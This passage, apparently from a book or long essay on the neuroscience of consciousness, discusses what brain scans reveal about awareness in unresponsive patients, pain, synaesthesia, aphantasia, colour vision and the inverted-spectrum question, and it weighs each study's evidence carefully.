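The 241 patients included people in a coma and people in the lower part of the minimally conscious state, as well as people diagnosed as vegetative. Minimally conscious patients in that lower part don't follow commands but show some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Doctors already knew these patients had some awareness, and the scan added to that, so the 25 percent is not the share of supposedly unconscious patients who turned out to be aware. People still often describe the result as one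 vegetative patient in four, and *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article about suffering in these patients, gives it as up to one in four of those with that diagnosis.

Of the other 112 patients, who could visibly follow commands, only 43 responded in the scanner or on EEG. *Pandora's Box*, a short commentary on the study, gives this as 38 percent. The test therefore missed about six in ten of these patients. They may have fallen asleep, lost track of the instruction or found half a minute of imagining too tiring. Results also depend on the task. In one comparison described in the review of imagery tests, healthy people did best when imagining tennis, but patients did better when imagining squeezing a hand.

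These figures make a positive result much more informative than a negative one. Suppose that the test detects 38 percent of aware patients and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of unaware ones, and that a doctor initially thinks a patient is as likely to be aware as not. A positive result raises the probability of awareness to 88 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to 39 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. Of the 60 patients who responded, 36 had been tested with both fMRI and EEG, though only a third of all patients had both. Using two tests raises the chance of detecting awareness, but also the chance of a false alarm in an unaware patient.

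### Why a followed command is better evidence than a decoded picture

V1 can register the tilt of a grating without the person doing anything, because signals from the eye arrive there whether or not anything further happens. Decoding a picture from the brain of an unresponsive patient would therefore show that part of the visual system was working, and the masking experiments show that this can happen in people who see nothing. Responses to speech have the same limitation. According to *Can she hear me?*, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues found in 2005 that brain activity in minimally conscious patients listening to language resembled that of healthy people, but hearing also happens without the person deciding anything.

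Imagining tennis for 30 seconds on request is stronger evidence of awareness than a decodable picture. The patient has to understand a sentence, start a task that no sound or picture is driving, continue after the words have ended, and stop when told. They then have to repeat this several times and switch to another task when the instruction changes. In healthy people, nobody has found unseen or unheard stimuli that can trigger anything so long and well organised. Sustained command-following is much rarer without awareness than a decodable picture is, so its Bayes factor is far higher.

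A patient who imagines tennis for "yes" is also giving a report, as a volunteer does by pressing a button, but without moving. Researchers need only a signal that the patient can switch on and off on purpose, so they can use activity in the supplementary motor area without having to show that it is the neural correlate of consciousness.

The argument has a gap because the evidence about what can happen without awareness comes from healthy brains. An injured brain might carry out a long instruction automatically. Nobody can rule this out, but the same doubt applies to a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand when asked, and doctors accept that as a sign of awareness.

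Even a clear result provides little information about what the patient experiences. The activity in the tennis task comes from an area that prepares movement, so it does not show that the patient pictured a court or a ball. People with aphantasia might well be able to do the task by thinking about how a serve feels. The activity in the house task does not show which house the patient had in mind, or whether the rooms looked like anything to them. The scan also cannot show what the patient's days are like between sessions, such as whether they can see the people at the bedside, are bored, or drift in and out of awareness.

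*Can she hear me?* focuses mainly on whether these patients suffer, which command-following does not settle either. Doctors can sometimes ask them. In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, whose doctors said he had been in a vegetative state for more than ten years, whether he was in pain, and the scan indicated that he was not. Such an answer is about as informative as any other one-word report of pain, and it takes several minutes of scanning to get.

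## People who report different visual experience

Scott Routley could answer a question about his own pain from inside a scanner, but nobody could have used that scan to tell whether he was in more pain than another patient. Rivalry experiments and most decoding studies compare a person with themselves, so anything peculiar to that person's brain, blood or way of answering is the same on both sides of the comparison. When researchers compare two people, they can mistake these peculiarities for a difference in experience.

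### The same heat, different pain

Pain shows the problem well because people can rate an identical stimulus very differently. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) scanned 101 people while heating their skin to 48 °C for ten seconds at a time. The volunteers' pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 0.07 to 10 and averaged 3.9.

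The heat produced strong activity in the expected places, including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate. But people who gave high ratings did not have detectably more activity there than people who gave ratings near zero. The team then applied Wager and colleagues' 2013 pain model. Its output was positive in all 101 people, but its correlation with their ratings was 0.002. A new decoder trained on the team's own data had a correlation of 0.13, which could easily occur by chance.

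The scans picked up a reliable difference in activity between 47 and 48 °C in the same people. The team also tested cold and sound.

| Stimulus | People | Range of ratings | Activity differed between two strengths, within people | Activity followed ratings, between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 48 °C | 101 | 0.07 to 10 | Yes | No |
| Cold, 0.5 °C | 73 | 0 to 6.82 | Yes | No |
| Sound, 90 decibels | 97 | 0 to 7.94 | Yes | Yes |

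For cold and sound, people's ratings of the two strengths did not differ reliably, but their brain activity did. In those cases, brain activity matched the strength of the stimulus better than it matched people's ratings.

Hoeppli and colleagues concluded that the ratings were accurate and that fMRI was a poor measure of differences in pain. They argued that people who gave low ratings felt less pain, because these people needed a bigger rise in temperature before their ratings went up reliably. That is some evidence, but it also comes from ratings, and someone who uses only the bottom of the scale has less room to show a small difference.

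With 101 people, a correlation of 0.002 has a margin of error from about −0.19 to 0.20, so a weak link is still possible. People who rated the sound as louder did tend to have more activity in the auditory cortex and insula, so comparisons between people can sometimes work.

Comparisons between people are harder because the BOLD signal depends on a person's blood vessels as well as their neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann's neurons respond with 10 units to a 47 °C stimulus and 12 units to a 48 °C stimulus, and that each unit raises her BOLD signal by 0.1 percent. Ben's neurons respond with 15 and 18 units, but each unit raises his signal by only 0.05 percent. Ben's signal would then rise by 0.75 and 0.9 percent and Ann's by 1 and 1.2 percent, even though his neurons respond more strongly.

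| | BOLD at 47 °C | BOLD at 48 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Ben | 0.75% | 0.9% |

For both Ann and Ben, the hotter stimulus gives the bigger signal, whatever their conversion rates. But Ann seems to respond more than Ben, although his neurons respond 50 percent more strongly. Each person also converts pain into a number on the scale in an unknown way, and this conversion too cancels out only when comparing one person's own ratings.

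Vision researchers who study unusual experience have the same difficulty. They sort people by their descriptions or behavior, look for a difference between the groups' scans, and use the descriptions to interpret whatever they find. When the scans and the descriptions have not matched, researchers have mostly kept the description and looked for an explanation of the scan, as Hoeppli and colleagues did.

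### Letters that have colours

For some people, a particular letter or word always evokes a particular colour. This is the best-studied form of synaesthesia, in which one kind of input triggers an additional experience of another kind. The pairings are arbitrary and differ between people. Researchers often check them by asking for the colour of each letter and then asking again, without warning, weeks or months later, because people who invented their colours would be unlikely to remember them all.

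Some synaesthetes report seeing colours when they read black letters or hear speech. If these colours resemble ordinary ones, the brain's colour areas should respond to the letters or speech. In 2002 Nunn and colleagues played words to people who hear them in colour, and reported activity in the left V4/V8, a region that responds to real colours. The region did not respond in controls, even after they had practised imagining a colour for each word. In 2005 Edward Hubbard and colleagues found that V4 responded more strongly to letters and numbers in six synaesthetes than in six controls.

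Hubbard and colleagues also reported that the synaesthetes who did best on visual tasks where their colours could help had the largest responses in early visual areas. But they tested only six synaesthetes, which is far too few for a reliable correlation.

Hupé and Dojat (2015), in *A critical review of the neuroimaging literature on synesthesia*, went back over this literature and were not convinced. They wanted at least two of three comparisons to agree before they would call an area a correlate of synaesthetic colour:

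- synaesthetes against controls, looking at the same letters;
- letters that evoke colours against shapes that do not, in the same synaesthetes;
- synaesthetic colours against real ones.

Nunn's study tested both groups but did not report a statistical test of the difference between them. Streicher and colleagues found the same omission in studies of unconscious processing.

Nine group studies of people who experience colours with letters or words reported comparing them with controls. Hupé and Dojat counted only differences found by searching the whole brain, with a proper correction for the size of the search. Three of the nine studies had found any, and no region appeared in more than one of the three. Two of the three came from Romke Rouw and Steven Scholte, who compared 18 synaesthetes with 18 controls in 2007, and 42 with 19 in 2010. The later study included everyone from the earlier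 one, but it did not find the difference near the colour areas that the earlier one had reported. The third study found 14 regions where the groups responded differently to letters and to made-up characters, but synaesthetes did not respond more strongly to the letters in any of them.

A search of the whole brain can miss a small effect, so Hupé and Dojat also looked at nine studies that had examined the area expected to produce the extra experience, usually a colour area. Six found no difference, one found a difference in the wrong direction, and two found the predicted result. One of those two, Hubbard's, only just passed a lenient test that ignores differences in the opposite direction. If there were no effect, nine tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one positive result about 37 percent of the time.

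In *Synaesthetic Colour in the Brain* (2010), van Leeuwen, Petersson and Hagoort compared 19 synaesthetes with 19 controls. They found a difference between the groups in a cluster of 21 voxels in a colour area (p = 0.052), but it did not appear in a second experiment with the same people.

That second experiment also directly tested whether synaesthetic and real colours use the same neurons. Brain areas usually respond less to something when it is repeated. If the synaesthetic red of a letter and the real red of a patch on the screen excite the same neurons, reading the letter should weaken the response to the patch. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no such weakening in the colour areas.

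Most of these studies were too small for their failure to find a difference to be strong evidence that none exists, as Hupé and Dojat acknowledge. With six people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is enormous. With 19 in each group, the difference still has to be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for the study to have the same chance. So the review undermines the claim that anyone has found a brain marker of synaesthesia, but it does not show that colour areas are uninvolved.

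Even a reliable V4 response to letters could come from synaesthetes imagining the colour in addition to whatever the letter evokes. *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia* cites a study in which 38 synaesthetes scored higher than controls on a questionnaire about the vividness of their mental images. It also cites an experiment in which deliberately imagining colours activated colour-responsive cortex in both synaesthetes and controls. Nunn's trained controls imagined colours without activating V4, which is evidence against the imagery explanation but does not fit well with the other experiment's result for controls.

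Hupé and Dojat suggest that synaesthesia may be a special kind of childhood memory, with a trace in the brain too subtle for current scanners. The failure to find a consistent marker is little reason to prefer this to the idea that the colours are sensory, because small studies would miss evidence of either. Even the most sceptical review in the field never concludes that synaesthetes are wrong about their colours.

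A more promising case may be ticker-tape synaesthesia, in which people see speech as written words, like subtitles. Hupé and Dojat do not count it as synaesthesia, because the link between a spoken word and its spelling is not arbitrary. In *Subtitled speech*, 17 such people listened to speech in a scanner. They showed more activity than matched controls in language areas of the left hemisphere and in areas on the underside of the brain, and these regions overlapped with those active during reading. The researchers had predicted this result, so it is stronger evidence than a difference found by searching without a prediction. The activity is consistent with seeing subtitles, but also with working out the spelling of each word without seeing anything. Most of the 17 also had other kinds of synaesthesia, which could account for some of the difference.

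Lahbari, Delsanti and colleagues (2026), in *Increased left fusiform surface area*, have since linked the same condition to a larger surface area in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. They call this a predisposition, but the size difference alone does not show whether it came before the condition.

### Trying to imagine without a picture

Between 1 and 4 percent of people report aphantasia, the lack of voluntary mental images. Researchers usually identify them with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture four scenes, such as a rising sun. Respondents rate four details of each scene from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), for a total score between 16 and 80.

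Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, studied what happens in V1 when people with aphantasia try to imagine something. They scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with ordinary imagery, according to Dolan (2025) in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*. Volunteers tried to imagine coloured, striped patches, with a cue indicating which patch to imagine and where in the visual field to place it. In other runs they looked at the patches. The aphantasic volunteers rated the vividness of their attempts at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

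A decoder could still tell from V1 which patch they had been trying to imagine, and did so as well as it did for the controls. The groups differed in three other ways:

- In the controls, a decoder trained on imagining worked on seeing, and the reverse. In people with aphantasia, neither worked.
- The left half of V1 handles the right half of the visual field, and the right half handles the left. The controls' activity followed this rule when they imagined a patch, but in people with aphantasia activity was stronger on the same side as the patch.
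- V1 responded less in people with aphantasia when they simply looked at the patches.

Joel Pearson, one of the team, takes this to mean that people with aphantasia have images "of a sort", but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious. In Matson's *Mind blindness decoded*, Pearson compares their brains to a computer that does the maths but never shows the result on a screen.

Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that activity of this kind should not count as imagery. Their reasons are clearest in the criteria that Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026) report in *The diversity of consciousness*. Unconscious visual imagery should occur in the visual system, differ according to what the person is imagining, resemble the activity for seeing the same thing, and help people do whatever conscious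 imagery helps them do. Chang's signal meets the first two criteria but fails the third.

Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, explains why it matters whether the V1 activity counts as imagery. People with aphantasia do well on many tasks that seem to need mental pictures, such as judging whether one shape is a rotated copy of another. The philosopher Bence Nanay proposed that unconscious images explain their success on some of these tasks. If the patterns in V1 do not carry over to seeing, the activity either represents something different from what seeing represents or represents the same thing in a different format. In both cases it lacks the features needed to explain how people solve the tasks. Blomkvist concludes that the data have produced a stalemate and that one study does not refute the theory.

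Whether the third condition holds is an empirical question, and another study found the opposite. *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* (Horikawa, 2025), a conference abstract from the researcher who led the dream study, describes decoders trained on brain activity recorded while people with aphantasia looked at pictures of objects. The decoders then identified what kind of object these people were trying to imagine, somewhat less accurately than in people with ordinary imagery but well above chance.

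Both results could be correct, because Chang and colleagues used stripes and recorded from V1, while Horikawa used objects and decoders covering many levels of detail. Even in people with ordinary imagery, seeing and imagining share patterns mostly in later visual areas. A decoder's failure to transfer between seeing and imagining is also weak evidence that the two share no patterns, particularly with 14 people. Chang's team did not track eye movements in the scanner, and small shifts of gaze towards or away from the imagined patch could affect a measure that depends on left and right.

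In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* (2024), Giulia Cabbai and colleagues blindfolded people and played them evocative sounds, such as a dog barking. When people with aphantasia merely listened, a decoder could identify the sound from activity in V1, though they reported no imagery. When they tried to picture what was making the sound, decoding fell to chance, whereas Chang had been able to decode deliberate attempts to imagine. Cabbai called the findings "puzzling" in Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness*. She suggested that aphantasia may combine two problems, one with generating images on purpose and one with experiencing those that arise unprompted.

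Two smaller pieces of evidence support Chang's claim that V1 carries information about the attempt to imagine something. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, scanned four people, three of them with aphantasia, in four sessions each. From early visual cortex they could decode the orientation of gratings that these people saw, remembered or tried to imagine. In the imagery task, arrows showed people which angle to use. The decoder might work just as well if someone kept that angle in mind for a few seconds without picturing a grating. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* found roughly this when strong and weak imagers had to remember an image across a short delay. The researchers could reconstruct the image equally accurately from both groups, including people with no imagery.

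Memory of the angle is a simple explanation for much of this. V1 can hold information about an angle, a sound or a word, and decoders detect it, but holding that information is not the same as having a picture. Monzel and colleagues note that people with damage to V1 can still have vivid images, so activity there may not be necessary for imagery.

Other researchers have looked for the cause outside the visual system. *Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations* (2026) compares the brain anatomy of 18 people with lifelong aphantasia and 18 with ordinary imagery. The researchers found differences in connections between the frontal and temporal lobes and in the cingulum, a tract that runs along the inner surface of the brain. They found no reliable differences in early visual cortex or the main visual pathways, and took this to mean that people with aphantasia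 form visual representations but lack conscious access to them.

The journal's reviewers objected that anatomy cannot distinguish this from a failure to generate images, since the same regions may help with both. They added that the visual pathways could be involved even though the study detected no difference in them. One considered a study with 18 people in each group exploratory, especially when it ran four separate searches for differences in the same 36 people.

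### What the imagery questionnaire measures

Any flaw in how researchers choose the groups affects all of these studies. In *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025), the philosopher Ian Phillips, who is aphantasic, gives several reasons to distrust the questionnaire.

Researchers disagree on which questionnaire scores count as aphantasia. Some require 16, the lowest possible, while others accept anything up to 23, 25 or 32. One person can reach 32 by rating all 16 images very faint, a 2 on each item, and another by reporting moderately clear images for eight items and none for the other eight. An average of their scans describes neither person. People who score 16 also differ. In one survey, 30 percent of them reported occasional brief flashes of imagery.

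People may also use the scale cautiously, as Phillips notes volunteers do in experiments on faint pictures. A person whose images are dim and fragmentary might reasonably answer that they have none. If so, part of what Chang and colleagues decoded could be faint conscious imagery that people left out of their ratings, and unconscious images would not be needed to explain it.

Phillips mainly objects to asking about "vividness" at all. Nobody would rank people's eyesight on one scale of vividness, since a person can have sharp vision and be unable to recognise faces. Imagery also has parts that can fail separately. Object imagery represents how something looks, including its colour, and spatial imagery represents where things are and how they would look after being moved. Some patients with brain damage have lost one and kept the other. Phillips argues that most people with aphantasia lack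 object imagery but can rotate shapes in their heads because they have spatial imagery, which the questionnaire does not ask about.

This would explain much of the evidence, including good performance on spatial tasks. It is harder to apply to Chang's results, in which decoders could detect which striped patch a person had in mind. Phillips notes that activity in early visual cortex need not be distinctively visual, because researchers have decoded sounds from it in blindfolded people.

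Phillips thinks it unlikely that people with aphantasia have ordinary visual images and merely describe them differently, as a more extreme sceptic could suggest. Many of them, Phillips included, report clear auditory imagery, and it would be odd if they understood what an image is for sounds but not for pictures.

People with aphantasia, who report no visual images, also differ from people with ordinary imagery on tests that do not rely on self-report. If people with ordinary imagery picture a green pattern just before a rivalry display of green and red, they are more likely to see green first. People with aphantasia show no such bias. Their pupils do not shrink when they imagine something bright, and they hardly sweat when they read a frightening story, though they do sweat at frightening pictures. Chang's team used the rivalry test to confirm the questionnaire scores. These tests are stronger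 evidence than any scan so far that the two groups differ, and they are much cheaper.

Suppose someone used Chang's result to diagnose aphantasia in strangers whenever a decoder trained on seeing failed on imagining. A generous assumption is that the decoder fails for everyone with aphantasia and for only one in ten other people, perhaps because they moved or lost concentration. Among 1,000 people, it would then fail for all of the roughly 40 who have aphantasia and for 96 of the other 960. Only 29 percent of the people diagnosed would have aphantasia. The study's groups of 14 and 18 people are too small to show whether the real failure rates are this favorable.

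### A weak signal for red and green

Synaesthetes and people with aphantasia have no known difference in their eyes, so nobody knows beforehand what a scan should show. Red-green colour deficiency is better understood. People with the most common form, anomalous trichromacy, have the usual three kinds of colour receptor, but two of them respond to nearly the same wavelengths. The brain works out how red or green something is from the difference between those two receptors' responses, which is small in these people.

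A reddish patch might produce responses of 60 and 40 in the two receptors of a person with ordinary vision, and 60 and 54 in those of a person with anomalous trichromacy. The difference would be 20 for the first person and 6 for the second. If colour experience simply followed this difference, the patch should look much duller to the second person. But people with anomalous trichromacy have often described and judged colours as stronger than the difference in their receptor responses would predict.

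In 2021, Katherine Tregillus and colleagues looked for an explanation by scanning small groups of people with and without the deficiency as they viewed red-green patterns of varying contrast. They ran two experiments with different tasks to check that the results did not depend on how people paid attention. V1 responded less in people with the deficiency, as expected from their receptors, but in parts of V2 and V3 the two groups' responses were indistinguishable. Tregillus and colleagues concluded that the brain had amplified the weak signal early in visual cortex.

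Amplifying a signal does not restore lost information. If the brain multiplies the difference of 6 by about 3.3, it gets back to 20, but random noise that had shifted the original signal by 2 in either direction also grows, to nearly 7. A person could then see a red apple as strongly red and still be unable to tell apart two similar reds that other people distinguish easily. This fits the behaviour of people with the condition, who often use colour names normally but fail tests that require fine distinctions.

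This is the best founded of the group comparisons because researchers can predict the brain's input from a physical difference in the eye. Scanning then shows that the deficit shrinks on the way through the cortex, which researchers could not learn from the receptors alone. Because the groups were small, responses described as "indistinguishable" could still differ moderately.

What the scan says about experience depends on the descriptions, however. V1 differed between the groups and V2 did not. Tregillus and colleagues could connect the later areas with how colours look because people with the condition had already reported richer colours than expected. Had they reported a washed-out world, the same scans would have pointed to V1. An equal response in V2 is also compatible with colours that look different to the two groups. (Whether two people with ordinary colour vision see the same red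 is a further problem.)

### The size of V1

The surface area of V1 differs by a factor of about 2.5 between people with no neurological condition, according to Phillips. In 2011 Samuel Schwarzkopf, Chen Song and Geraint Rees asked whether this affects what people see. They used two illusions in which objects of the same size look larger or smaller depending on what surrounds them. In one, the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones.

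Their design had two advantages over most comparisons between people. First, volunteers compared the sizes of objects instead of rating how vivid something was, so the experimenters could express the strength of the illusion as a percentage of the object's size. Second, the team measured the area of V1 by finding which part of the cortex responded to each part of the visual field. This method uses the location of the BOLD response and largely ignores its strength, so differences in blood vessels matter much less than in the example of Ann and Ben.

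Among 30 volunteers, those with a smaller V1 saw stronger illusions. The sizes of V2 and V3 did not predict illusion strength in the same way. Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggested that this is because neurons in V1 influence their neighbours over a roughly fixed distance, which covers more of the visual field in a small V1. For instance, an influence that reaches 6 millimetres spans two degrees of the visual field in a V1 with three millimetres per degree, and three degrees in a V1 with two millimetres per degree. The surrounding circles would therefore have more effect on how the central circle looks to someone with a smaller V1.

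Thirty people is a small sample for a correlation, so the published value is probably too high. But the anatomical measure is stable, and later work has supported the link in ways that depend less on comparing people. In 2013 Schwarzkopf and Rees connected the illusion with the amount of V1 devoted to the centre of gaze. People also misjudge size by different amounts in different parts of their own visual field, and in 2016 Christina Moutsiana and colleagues found that these errors correlated with how finely the matching part of V1 was tuned to position. This is closer to a comparison within one person, where inferences from a scan are more reliable.

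V1 size also seems to correlate with the strength and precision of people's mental images, according to evidence Phillips cites. Other work suggests that people with a smaller V1 have stronger images, so one would expect people with aphantasia to have a larger V1, but the Paris team found no reliable difference in its size.

Brain scans come closer to predicting the strength of a person's size illusion than any other individual difference in how things look, but the prediction is still not very accurate. Even a correlation of 0.5 between V1 area and illusion strength would account for a quarter of the variation, and would reduce the typical error in guessing one person's illusion by only 13 percent compared with guessing the average for everybody. Participants in the 2011 study could show the strength of their illusion directly by saying which of two circles looked bigger.

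## Whether two people see the same red

Researchers group people with aphantasia, synaesthesia or a strong size illusion by differences in what they say or do. Philosophers have long worried about a difference that would never show in behaviour, which they call the inverted spectrum. Ann and Ben both call tomatoes red and grass green, and they would sort a box of coloured pencils into the same piles. But perhaps the experience Ann has when she looks at a tomato is the one Ben has when he looks at grass, and vice versa.

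### An exchange that nobody could notice

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined that a violet gave one man the experience that a marigold gave another, and vice versa. Both men would tell the flowers apart and call them by the usual names, and neither could discover the difference, because "one man's mind could not pass into another man's body". Locke guessed that people's experiences are very nearly alike. He thought there were many reasons for this opinion but did not give them.

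No one would notice the exchange, because of how people learn colour words. Adults taught Ben the word "red" by pointing at tomatoes and fire engines, and he attached it to whatever experience those things gave him. If someone asks him whether a tomato looks red, he will sincerely say yes.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made the idea harder to dismiss in a 1982 paper, *The Inverted Spectrum*, by starting with a single person. If Ann woke up one morning and grass looked the way tomatoes had looked the day before, she would notice and say so. That story makes sense, and other people would have good evidence that her experience had changed. Shoemaker argued that if colours can be swapped within one person from one day to the next, it also makes sense to say that they are swapped between two people, even though neither has an earlier experience to compare with.

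Ned Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) describes the opposite case. Block imagined a planet where the sky is yellow and the grass is red, but people call the sky "blue" and the grass "green". Scientists fit a sleeping traveller from Earth with colour-reversing lenses and take the traveller there. The two reversals cancel out, so the sky looks the same as it did on Earth. After many years, the traveller's word "blue" comes to mean yellow, as it does for the locals, but the traveller's experience of the sky has not changed. A decoder trained on the traveller's scans from Earth would output "blue" under the yellow sky, which would be correct about the experience but not about the sky.

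There may even be a physical way for red and green to change places. The eye has two kinds of colour receptor, or cone, that respond mainly to longer wavelengths, and they contain different pigments. In some forms of colour blindness, one kind contains the other's pigment. In the 1970s Thomas Piantanida proposed that this could happen to both kinds in the same man, exchanging the pigments, and estimated that it would occur in about 14 men in 10,000. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in 1996 that such men might see red where others see green, but nobody has identified one. It is also unclear whether the exchange would reach the brain, because the nerve cells behind the cones may treat a cone according to the signals it sends rather than its type.

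Smaller differences certainly exist. When experimenters ask people with normal colour vision to pick the green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, their choices range from about 490 to 520 nanometres. Light of 505 nanometres therefore looks slightly blue to some people and slightly yellow to others. But this difference shows up in what people choose, so it's not the kind Locke had in mind.

### Reading colour from a single brain

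Before comparing two brains, researchers had to find out whether a scan reveals colour at all. For *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) showed five people eight colours of equal lightness, spaced evenly around the hue circle. Each colour appeared for 1.5 seconds as slowly drifting rings. Meanwhile, the volunteers watched a stream of letters in the centre and pressed a button whenever a white K came just before a black one, which kept their attention off the colours.

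An area's average response did not reliably distinguish colours, so any information about colour had to be in the pattern of responses across voxels. A decoder could identify the colour from that pattern in V1, V2, V3, V4 and VO1, a colour-responsive area just in front of V4. It failed in several other visual areas, including LO1, on the outer side of the occipital lobe. With data from all 18 scanning sessions combined, it was right more than 80 percent of the time in V1, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

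Brouwer and Heeger combined the sessions by stacking all five people's voxels side by side, so each person's voxels contributed to both the training and the test data. This gives a decoder more voxels to work with, but it does not test whether a decoder trained on one person would work on another.

They also used forward inference. They treated each voxel as a mixture of six idealised channels, each responding most strongly to a different hue, and estimated the mixture from the scans. This model could reconstruct a colour they had left out of the training data, much as the models of Kay and colleagues could identify a new photograph.

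They decoded colour best from V1, but similar colours produced similar patterns only in V4 and VO1. Colours can be easy to decode even when their patterns don't reflect how similar they look. Suppose that red excites only voxel A, orange only voxel B, and yellow only voxel C. A decoder will never confuse them, but each pattern is equally far from the other two, so the patterns don't reflect that orange looks more like red than yellow does. V1 was closer to this case, while in V4 and VO1 the patterns for the eight colours followed the order of the hue circle.

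This makes V4 and VO1 better candidates than V1 for areas that track how colours look, although activity in V1 is a better guide to which colour is on the screen. Some caution is needed because Brouwer and Heeger took the order of the colours from a standard colour space, which summarises the judgments of an average observer. Bannert and Bartels's later results, in *Human V4 Activity Patterns Predict Behavioral Performance in Imagery of Object Color* (2018), are consistent with this role for V4. They found that seeing a colour and imagining an object of that colour share patterns in human V4 (hV4), and that activity there was linked to how well people did on the imagery task.

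People who see a red patch may silently say "red", and a decoder might pick up the word instead of the colour. Recordings with more precise timing help to exclude this explanation. In *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, a decoder could read colour from EEG between about 150 and 350 milliseconds after a patch appeared. The best electrodes were at the back of the head, on the side opposite the patch, as expected for a visual signal but not for a word.

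MEG can also separate colour from brightness. *Temporal dynamics of the neural representation of hue and luminance polarity* reports that brain activity patterns for hue last longer than those for whether a patch is lighter or darker than its background. This may explain why people remember an object's hue better than its brightness. All of these decoders learned to identify the colour on the screen, and none was tested on a person whose brain data it had not been trained on.

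### Predicting colour from other people's brains

Brains differ in size and folding, so voxel 500 may cover the centre of the visual field in Ann's scan and the left edge in Ben's. A decoder trained on Ann's pattern for red can't be used on Ben's scan until somebody works out which of his voxels have the same function as hers.

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, solved this without using colour. They scanned 15 adults with normal colour vision as a flickering black-and-white checkerboard moved across the visual field. Voxels that respond to the same position have the same function in different people's brains. In other runs, the same participants looked at a dot in the centre of expanding red, green or yellow rings, each shown at a high and a low brightness. According to Technology Networks' *Do We All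 See Red the Same Way?*, participants pressed a button whenever the rings briefly flickered in brightness.

Invented numbers for two voxels in each of two people show how the checkerboard helps. Suppose that, in some visual area, cortex that handles the centre of the visual field responds slightly more to yellow, and cortex that handles the edge responds slightly more to red. (Technology Networks describes one area that behaves like this.)

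| On the screen | Ann, voxel 1 | Ann, voxel 2 | Ben, voxel 1 | Ben, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard at the centre | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Checkerboard at the edge | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Yellow rings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Red rings | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A decoder trained on Ann learns that a stronger response in voxel 1 means yellow. It is wrong every time when applied directly to Ben's data. But the checkerboard rows show that Ben's voxel 2 responds like Ann's voxel 1. Once the experimenter swaps Ben's columns, the decoder identifies both colours correctly, even though it was not trained on his responses to colour.

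With thousands of voxels, the exchange is done by a method called shared response modelling, which other researchers had mostly used on scans of people watching films. It describes each person's data as

Xᵢ ≈ WᵢS

where Xᵢ holds the responses of person i's voxels over time, S is a small set of time courses common to everybody, and Wᵢ is a table of weights specific to that person. In the example of Ann and Ben, the weights simply record which voxel covers the centre. Bannert and Bartels estimated the weights from the checkerboard scans alone, then used them to translate everybody's colour scans into the common form. They trained a classifier on 14 people and tested it on the one they had left out.

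The classifier identified both the colour and the brightness that the left-out person was viewing. In *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, Dolan (2025) describes its accuracy as significantly above chance. With three colours, chance is 33 percent, and a classifier that was right 45 percent of the time could pass a significance test, as could one that was right 90 percent of the time. Above-chance accuracy therefore shows that people's patterns have something in common, but not how much.

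Bannert and Bartels also predicted which colour would produce the strongest response in each of a new person's voxels. This worked best in early areas such as V1 and V2, but it also worked in hV4 and in LO1, where Brouwer and Heeger had failed to decode colour.

The result depends on colour and place being connected in the brain. In every area, each colour had its own map of strong and weak responses across the visual field. The maps differed between areas, but each area's maps were similar across volunteers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Do We See the Same Colors as Others?*, Jenny Bosten, a colour vision scientist at the University of Sussex, found this surprising and said it might change how researchers think about colour in the cortex.

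Part of the explanation may lie in the retina, where cones are densest at the centre. But if every area simply inherited its bias from the retina, the maps should look more alike from area to area. *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, 2025) attributes the shared organisation to an unidentified evolutionary pressure. That is a guess, and any shared pattern of development would explain it equally well.

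The experiment had only 15 volunteers and three colours. It did not include blue, which the visual system is known to handle differently. The title of the institute's announcement refers to "all humans", which is a broad claim to base on 15 people.

### What an exchange would do to the decoder

News stories presented the study as an answer to the old question of whether two people see the same red. Sanders's headline, *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, is more careful than most, and her answer is "a resounding maybe". Bannert went further, telling Dolan in an interview that people's colour experiences could differ drastically even if their neural patterns are similar.

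Suppose Ben's experiences of red and green are the reverse of Ann's, but they have the same patterns of brain activity.

| Rings on the screen | Pattern in both brains | Ann's experience | Ben's experience | Decoder's output for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | P | The one she calls red | The one Ann calls green | "Red" |
| Green | Q | The one she calls green | The one Ann calls red | "Green" |

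The decoder learned from scans of Ann and 13 others to associate pattern P with red rings. Ben's scan shows P, so the decoder outputs "red", and the experimenter marks it correct because the rings were red. Neither the training nor the scoring uses the two columns about experience, so changing them would not affect the accuracy.

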